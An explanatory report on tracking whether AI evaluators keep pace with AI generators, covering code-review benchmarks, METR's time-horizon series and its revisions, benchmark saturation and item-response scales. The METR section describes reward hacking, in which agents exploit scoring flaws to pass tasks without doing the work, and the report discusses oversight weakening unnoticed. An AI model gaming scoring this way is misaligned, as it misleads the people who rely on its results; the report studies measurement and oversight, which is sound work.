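# Tracking whether AI evaluation keeps pace with AI generation: lessons from published AI trend series

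## What a generator–evaluator lag series would measure

A *generator* is an AI system that produces work such as program code, mathematical proofs or research reports. An *evaluator* judges that work, and can be a human expert, a person working with AI help, a second AI model, or a reward model (a model that developers train to score other models' outputs). Both improve over time, but not necessarily at the same speed. The *generator–evaluator lag* is the time from when generators first reach a level of difficulty to when evaluators can first reliably judge work of that difficulty. A lag series would be a regularly published measurement of this delay.

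### A code change and its reviewer

Suppose an AI agent rewrites a company's payment system and submits a forty-file pull request, which is a proposed change that must be approved before it joins the shared code. A reviewer, who may be a senior engineer or another AI agent, must judge whether the change is correct. The first agent is the generator and the reviewer is the evaluator. Scoring the reviewer also requires *ground truth*, the correct verdict on the change, which must be established independently of the reviewer.

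Ground truth is hard to establish. Automated tests give a clear pass or fail, but passing them doesn't mean that a change is good enough to use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. (The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise after feedback, so the figure doesn't show what they could have achieved with it.) OpenAI points out that tests can also fail solutions that work, because programmers write them to validate one specific change. Human review comments don't provide a definitive answer either, since even expert reviewers disagree about design and maintainability, according to *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI code reviewers.

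Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, got around this by starting from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They collected bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects, including some that reviewers caught before the change went in and some that surfaced only afterwards. They then traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it. An AI reviewer received the project as it stood at that moment, without being told that a bug existed, and wrote a ranked list of findings. Three AI judges voted on whether any of the top five findings matched the known bug. The reviewer caught 47.7% of the bugs with the best model of February 2026 and 71.9% with the best model of July.

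Performance varied widely around the average. The July reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that humans had found before merging, but only 64.2% of those that humans had let through. AI reviewers did worse on larger changes, and their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on one company's private code, where more of the bugs made sense only to someone who knew the wider project. Even within code review, then, how good evaluators are depends on the level of difficulty, which is why the definition of the lag specifies one. Every task in the test contains a bug, so the score doesn't measure how often a reviewer would reject a change that was fine.

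### Why a widening lag would matter

Developers rely on evaluators' judgments at nearly every stage of building and using a model. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) lists selecting training data, aligning models, and choosing among candidate answers when a model is in use. A weak evaluator does the most lasting damage during training, when the model produces many answers, an evaluator scores them, and the developer trains the model towards those that scored well. If the evaluator cannot distinguish sound proofs from merely plausible ones, the model learns to produce plausible proofs whether or not they are sound.

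Decisions about release and supervision depend on the same ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, argues in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on people being able to audit models before deployment, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. An evaluator that has fallen behind still returns verdicts, but it approves bad work about as easily as good work, and people can't detect this from the approval alone.

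*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what this lag might look like inside a company. The study followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of changes, down from 39%, and the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.

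Yet the share of changes that the firm later had to reverse did not rise. Perhaps the AI reviewers were good enough, or the defects were a kind that takes longer to surface. He and colleagues read their data as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out slower harms. Measuring what the reviewers could detect at each level of difficulty would help separate the two explanations.

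The firm's trouble was mostly volume. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the quantity of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it exceeds expert understanding. A series that gave evaluators unlimited time would miss this problem, so "judging reliably" has to mean doing so within a stated budget of hours or money.

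Even with a budget attached, the lag would cover only part of the problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, and separates both from oversight capacity, the ability to provide it. A lag series would measure only capacity, and a company with an excellent evaluator can still skip the review to save money. The need for oversight can also fall. Chan and colleagues note that more capable AI systems might make fewer errors than people do, in which case a longer lag could be tolerable. This is a good reason not to treat the lag as a direct measure of danger, but a weaker objection to measuring it, since anyone who claims that errors have become rare needs an evaluator able to find them.

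### Why benchmark scores do not already supply one

A time series records the same quantity, on a comparable scale, at repeated dates. Scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, form such a series until the benchmark reaches *saturation*, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Later models may be far better, but their scores can barely rise.

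Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is across 60 language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected statistical error in that gap. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio, so it approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. They call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which means the gap is no more than about 0.6 times the expected error. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold. Some of these may be cases where the leading models cluster at a mediocre score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation and admit is hard to tell apart from saturation. Stagnation causes a similar problem for a time series, because the benchmark scores no longer distinguish the leading models.

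A score can also rise because of *contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. The model may then be recalling an answer when it appears to work one out. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure the best coding models partly for this reason, according to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a researchers' newsletter. The usual defence is a *held-out test*, whose items the testers keep from developers. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with held-out tests saturated about as much as public ones, but their sample included only four held-out benchmarks, so the evidence is thin. Keeping items secret protects against memorised answers, but models can still improve until the test is too easy.

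Testers respond by writing harder tests, which breaks the series. A score of 90% on the old test and a score of 40% on the new one are not on the same scale, so they cannot be read as a trend until somebody works out how the two relate.

A lag series would face all of these problems in both the generators' tasks and the evaluators' tasks. It would also face a problem of its own, because the ground truth has to stay more reliable than the evaluators under test, and at the frontier (the best performance that any tested system has reached so far) those evaluators may be the best available. One solution is to wait for errors to surface, as Yang and colleagues in effect did with bugs, but then the newest and hardest work is the last to get a trustworthy verdict.

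### A lag in months, a gap in points

A chart of generator and evaluator ability would show dates on the horizontal axis and task difficulty on the vertical axis, measured by the hours a human expert would need. One rising curve would show the hardest work generators can do, and a second rising curve below it would show the hardest work evaluators can judge reliably. The vertical distance between the curves on a given date is a *score gap*, the difference between the two systems' scores. The horizontal distance at a given difficulty is the lag. If generators first reach difficulty *d* at time t_G(d) and evaluators first reach it at time t_E(d), the lag is t_E(d) − t_G(d).

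The lag and the gap can move quite differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that generators reach four-hour tasks in January 2025, evaluators reach them in September 2025, and both curves double every four months. The lag stays at eight months. In September 2025 generators are at 16 hours and evaluators at 4, a gap of 12 hours. By May 2026 they are at 64 and 16, a gap of 48 hours. Someone tracking only the gap would report that the situation had become four times worse, although the lag had not changed. On a percentage scale the gap can mislead in the opposite direction, because it shrinks as both curves approach 100%, whatever the lag.

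Published work does not always distinguish a lag in time from a gap in scores. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits academic studies of AI for relying on outdated models, and despite its title, its main measure is a score gap. It uses the research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and subtracts the score of the model in each study from that of the best model then available. The stated reason is that counting months since a model's release ignores the difference between a cheap model and a top one released on the same day. This is a fair objection to counting from release dates, but it does not apply to a lag between two frontiers at equal difficulty. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, uses "lag" in a third sense, to mean the delay before testers detect a new risk.

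Measuring the lag in months has its own drawback, because nobody can compute the lag at a level that evaluators have not yet reached. A publisher could print only a minimum, such as "fourteen months so far", and this would usually be true of the levels that policymakers care about most.

The difficulty axis also needs a unit. For code, one possible unit is the time an experienced engineer, working without AI, would need to reproduce a change. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate this time for each of 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of their working days, contributors produced changes estimated at more than 24 hours of such work. The time needed to check a change can be very different, since a two-day change might take ten minutes to verify or a week. A lag series could show how much checking time varies among changes that take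 equally long to write, which would be one of its more interesting results.

### A research term that often means the reverse

The phrase "generation–verification gap", common in research on this subject, is easy to misread. It usually means that a model is better at checking outputs than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of a model that does better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?". The paper distinguishes factual gaps like this one from computational gaps, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it, and aesthetic gaps, where a model prefers writing that it could not have produced.

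In this usage a large gap is desirable, because a model that checks better than it writes can learn from its own corrected output. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) calls the gap positive when verification accuracy exceeds generation accuracy. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines it as the improvement from reweighting a generator's answers by a verifier's scores, so the gap for a generator that is right 99% of the time is at most 0.01.

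Saad-Falcon and colleagues reverse the sign, defining the gap as the probability that at least one of several sampled answers is correct, minus the probability that the verifier picks a correct one. A large value means that good answers exist but the verifier fails to find them, which is much closer to the worry behind a lag series. Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, reports a gap of this kind on competition mathematics, with one model reaching a correct answer on 54.7% of problems and selecting one on 41.9%. Whichever sign a paper uses, all of these quantities compare abilities at a single moment, so none of them is a lag.

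### Whether anyone publishes such a series

As of late 2026, no organisation appears to publish a regular generator–evaluator lag series, though some of the parts exist. Yang and colleagues traced an evaluator curve for code review across several months of model releases, but only in a single paper and without a generator curve on the same difficulty scale. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how far AI has automated their own research, including how often staff step in. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed these figures and found that none covers whether staff understand the work, and that neither company has named a level at which the figures would trigger limits.

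Chan and colleagues come closest to a design with their proposal for "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". A company would sample its AI-generated outputs, record what review each one received, and track which turned out to be defective, how severely, and how long the defect went unnoticed. Somebody would first have to build a system for tagging and tracking outputs, and Chan and colleagues rank the retrospectives as the most laborious of their oversight metrics. The resulting defect rates would also cover only one company and use its own definition of a defect, and estimating a lag from them would take considerable further work.

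AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because many of the properties oversight depends on are not routinely tracked. In the institute's full report, Jordan Taylor and his co-authors recommend that developers measure, report and forecast changes in these properties.

Series that track only generators are much further along and are the obvious precedents. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. It shows the value of anchoring a scale in something outside AI, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) identifies as the method's key idea. Epoch AI's index offers a way for a series to continue when its benchmarks are replaced. Government estimates of how many months one group of models trails another are the closest precedent for expressing a difference in capability as time.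 In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI, a public body, builds trends from its own tests. The annual AI indexes show how a fixed publication date can hold an audience while the measures keep changing.

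## How METR measures and updates task horizons

METR published its time-horizon graph in March 2025. Since then, it has enlarged the test behind the graph, corrected a statistical error, and run short of tasks that the best models fail. METR has done much of this work in public, so outsiders can see what maintaining such a series involves.

METR publishes time horizons at two success rates, 50% and 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert four hours. The model usually finishes much faster. Short tasks strung together don't count as a long task, so METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

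### From timed experts to a horizon

METR publishes its results on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on its tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, METR records a four-hour task. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

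Next, METR connects the model to a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and manages how it uses them. Staff use a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. The agent then makes six independent runs at each task in a separate, larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. (A March 2026 METR analysis gives eight as the typical number of attempts per task.) The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

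Some passing scores come from *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them. So even a series that measures generators depends on evaluators, and its horizons would be too high if agents learned to cheat in ways the reviewers missed.

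The last step is to fit a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that predicts the probability of success p from the length of the task t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

METR models a model's probability of completing a task of length t as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The tasks come in about 80 families of similar problems, and each task's weight is one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

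Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% horizon, h, of four hours and β = 1. On a one-hour task, t/h is 1/4, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%, which makes one hour the model's 80% horizon. On a 16-hour task, the predicted rate is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would drop to 15 minutes.

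Real curves are closer to the flatter case. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who wants to hand work to a model without checking it.

A 50% success rate can average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was a little over two hours in the original version of the series. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

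METR estimates uncertainty by repeating the fit on random resamples of task families, tasks and attempts. It then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, which gives the doubling time.

### Version 1.1 and the doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, evaluated 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. But only 14 of the suite's 170 tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

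In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for the best models. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the 14 before, and the rest were estimates.

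At the same time, METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. It ran five models on the old tasks under both systems to measure the effect. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under Vivaria, but METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

Some individual estimates moved a long way. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Since older models tended to fall and newer ones to rise, the trend since 2023 became steeper. METR gives these doubling times for the 50% horizon, with confidence intervals in brackets:

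| Period covered | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days, using version 1.0 estimates for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the version does. Depending on the row and column, task horizons double every three months or every six and a half months.

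METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it added them without rigid selection criteria. If so, part of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks. This would be a serious problem for a lag series. If a publisher revised the generators' tasks but not the evaluators' tasks, the measured lag could grow or shrink by months even if neither side's abilities had changed.

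### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. The earlier fits had used *regularization*, a penalty on large parameter values. Penalizing large values of β made every curve slightly too flat.

A model near the top of the suite passes most of the tasks, so the data mainly determine the part of its curve where success is high. If the curve declines too gently from there, it reaches 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the 50% horizon. According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. The 80% horizons had generally been too low before the correction.

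A 20% error is small compared with the published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. But it affected the newest models most, which makes the trend harder to interpret. METR says its results are becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the task suite saturates.

### The 16-hour ceiling

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. As of March 2026, its suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, described version 1.1 as "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release.

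*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally, partly because the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Even so, by March she thought her January prediction of about 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was much too conservative.

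On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated the model's task horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five tasks in the suite were at least 16 hours long. At version 1.1's doubling time of 131 days, that interval spans nearly a year of progress. A lag computed from estimates like this could be wrong by several months in either direction, and that error may be as large as the lag itself.

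### The November 2026 update

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It covers public models and the capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research.

The new suite includes tasks much longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, so the exponential trend continues. But most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. The jump from 12 or 16 hours to a working week may also partly reflect the change of tasks, as happened on a smaller scale with version 1.1.

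METR also added work that software can't score. In one task, models designed AI evaluations that METR might use in its own research, and staff judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it. The summary's "none" therefore leaves out a fair amount of progress.

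In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task tests how well models evaluate work, in a series that otherwise tracks how well they generate it. But there are only a few such judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is much harder to study and especially to quantify. METR can't yet say how fast models are improving at it, which is the information most needed to track whether evaluation lags behind generation.

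METR also reported in February that its randomised trials of AI's effect on developers' speed had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the trials probably understated the effect.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, measures how much faster people work with one model than with another. Participants all tried to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, which METR assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of how long the task would take an unaided expert, but it covers only one task and doesn't place either model on a scale of difficulty.

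### Models without a measurement

The series has gaps. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. It tells readers not to treat its figures as a complete record of the most capable models.

METR does not measure every model, mainly because its capacity is limited. It gives priority to evaluations that inform assessments of the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Openly available models are harder to test because METR must find a company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the private tasks. METR says it publishes once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind.

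Past results also have gaps, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 previously measured models for version 1.1. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some of the oldest would have needed major scaffold changes, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

These are sensible ways to ration staff time, but a missing model can distort a series that records when models first reach a given horizon. If METR doesn't measure the first model to reach eight hours, the recorded date will be too late. In a series that tracks the lag between generation and evaluation, missing a generator would make the lag look shorter, while missing an evaluator would make it look longer.

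### Clean tasks and real work

The most common criticism is that METR's tasks don't resemble real jobs. The tasks are self-contained and have precise instructions, and most can be scored automatically. Real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a codebase and the opinions of other people.

METR largely agrees. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that someone who knows the project would often be faster. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that they scored substantially lower when people judged their output as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR's study of software maintainers supports these findings.

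Time horizons also depend on the field being measured. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for several kinds of software and reasoning tasks were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at around 0.6 doublings a year.

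*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to quantify how METR's time horizons differ from those in real work. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the two companies. At 80% success, he estimated a horizon of about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's graph were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

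Naam, not METR, produced those higher figures by converting scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index into time horizons, so errors in the conversion add to any real difference between tests and work. METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a factor of 40 is within the range it expects. Naam's objection applies most strongly to forecasts for ordinary jobs made by extending METR's trend line. It would apply equally to a lag series built on clean tasks, which would measure evaluators on the work that is easiest to judge.

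### How few tasks can move the result

*How to game the METR plot* argues that too few tasks determine a leading model's horizon. It counts only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, many of them in cybersecurity and machine learning, areas where AI companies already train their models to do well. A model that succeeded at one or two more tasks would have a noticeably longer horizon.

METR checked whether the public tasks in its suite, about 15% of the total, affected its results. Removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

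These tasks are public, so contamination is possible, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks suggested that Opus 4.6 had not memorised them. The model also seems to be good at this type of problem in general. METR's interpretation is that a few tasks can have a large effect on a model's horizon, which nearly concedes the critics' point.

### Uncertain human times

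The human times are another weak point. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With this much noise, the longest measured times are likely to be exaggerated, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

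METR used two methods to estimate how much its time horizons may be overstated. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. In the other method, METR added noise to the data, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested a reduction of 25 to 40% for Opus 4.6, although METR warns against relying on the exact figures.

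ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found an error that works in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful human attempts at each task. Including failed attempts increases the estimated task lengths and raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

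The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. The trend would change if the error grew with task length, for example if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

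### The choice of curve

The logistic curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails a trivial task. Models occasionally do, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

METR then tried about ten other ways to fit the data. The estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and two at 80%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on unseen task families. The reasonable alternatives mostly lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but kept them within the published intervals. METR concludes that task selection matters more than the choice of curve.

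METR relies heavily on error bars to defend its estimates. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) cites its original estimate for Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and adds that "we mean those error bars". This is a fair answer to people who quote only the central figure, but the error bars leave out the uncertainty in the human times. Including it would widen them by 14%, according to ErnestScribbler.

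More fundamentally, human time may not track difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In version 1.1, GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so some of the growth between them may have required little improvement in ability.

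A lag would be more robust here than a score gap or a doubling time, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the dates used to compute it. This holds only if the scale puts tasks in the right order of difficulty for both generators and evaluators. Ordering tasks by the time needed to produce the work may not do that for evaluators.

### Upkeep and the price of long tasks

METR publishes its analysis code and raw results but keeps most of the tasks private. The published material let outsiders test whether the doubling time holds under other assumptions about how long the tasks take humans, and identify missing information, such as data on the people who attempted each task. These outside tests are a stronger reason to believe the doubling time than METR's own assurance would be.

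The results page has a dated change log and offers the estimates from versions 1.0 and 1.1 separately. The log shows, for example, that METR added GPT-5.4 on 10 April 2026 and that figures from before 3 March contain the regularization error. Anyone who cited a horizon in February can find out why the number has since changed. The 16-hour warning is equally useful and takes almost no effort to include. Publishing such a warning sooner might have helped, since METR had already called the suite nearly saturated in its report for the three months to February.

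Timing experts on long tasks is expensive. One successful human attempt at each of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 would take at least 248 hours of expert time, and METR's noise estimates suggest that one attempt per task isn't enough. METR must also pay for failed attempts. The cost of timing a task at the frontier doubles each time the horizon does.

METR has mostly responded by estimating task lengths instead of measuring them. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* discusses cheaper options, such as training AI judges to estimate task lengths or using data from ordinary work. It also suggests that the original measure may stop being worth maintaining, since most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours aren't self-contained. Many of the replacements would not use human hours as their unit, so the series would lose the scale that makes it easy to understand. A lag series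 on the same scale would cost even more, because it requires measuring how long experts take to check each piece of work as well as how long they take to produce it.

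## Putting many benchmarks on one scale and reading a lag in months

*Item response theory* is a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from a single table of right and wrong answers. It can place tasks on a difficulty scale without the human timings that METR needs. Test designers developed it for exams in which students answer different questions.

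Two organisations use this method to publish how far one group of AI models lags another. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index and measures how far *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, trail *closed* ones, which stay on their developers' servers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures how far Chinese models trail American ones. Nobody has yet used the method to compare generators with evaluators, but a series that did would face most of the same choices.

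### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. Item response theory handles this by giving each student an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, on the same scale. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory, with one parameter per question:

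p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that the model solves the task, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function that METR uses. A model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7, regardless of the task's difficulty.

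A computer estimates θ and δ, which can't be observed directly, by trying different values until the predictions match the results as closely as possible. For a single model, the best value of θ is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. Suppose a model attempts three tasks with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and solves two. At θ = 0 its expected number of successes is 0.73 + 0.50 + 0.27 = 1.5, which is too low. At θ = 0.8 it is 0.86 + 0.69 + 0.45 = 2.0, so the estimate is 0.8. The computer estimates task difficulties the same way, so a task that few models solve gets a high δ. It has to find all the abilities and difficulties together because each depends on the others.

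METR's curve has almost the same form. Its ability term is the logarithm of the model's time horizon, and its difficulty term is the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. CAISI instead infers difficulty from the models' results.

CAISI converts θ to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, CAISI scored the model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

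CAISI also weights the results so that each benchmark counts equally within its domain and each domain counts equally overall. Without weights, one set of 285 hacking problems would count about twice as much as three maths tests with 143 problems in total. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but no statistical test can show that hacking and maths deserve the same weight.

### A slope for each benchmark

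Epoch AI's index treats a whole benchmark as one question and predicts the model's score on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the new parameter α is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

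| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score for a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score for a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds from 1/4 to 4, which increases their logarithm by 2 × ln 4, or 2.77. Dividing that by the slope gives the number of points.

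In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) interpret the slope as a measure of how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks range from trivial to very hard, scores rise gradually as models improve, and the slope is shallow. If the tasks are all about equally hard, models go from failing most to passing most within a few points on the index, and the slope is steep. CAISI has less need for a slope because it fits individual tasks, so a benchmark with varied tasks appears as a wide range of δ values.

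Because of the slope, however, a point on Epoch AI's scale does not correspond to a fixed change in the odds of success. Ten extra points multiply the odds of a mark by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. In CAISI's version, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task.

The scale's zero point and unit are also arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one, which gave GPT-5 a score of 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

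### Comparing models that never took the same test

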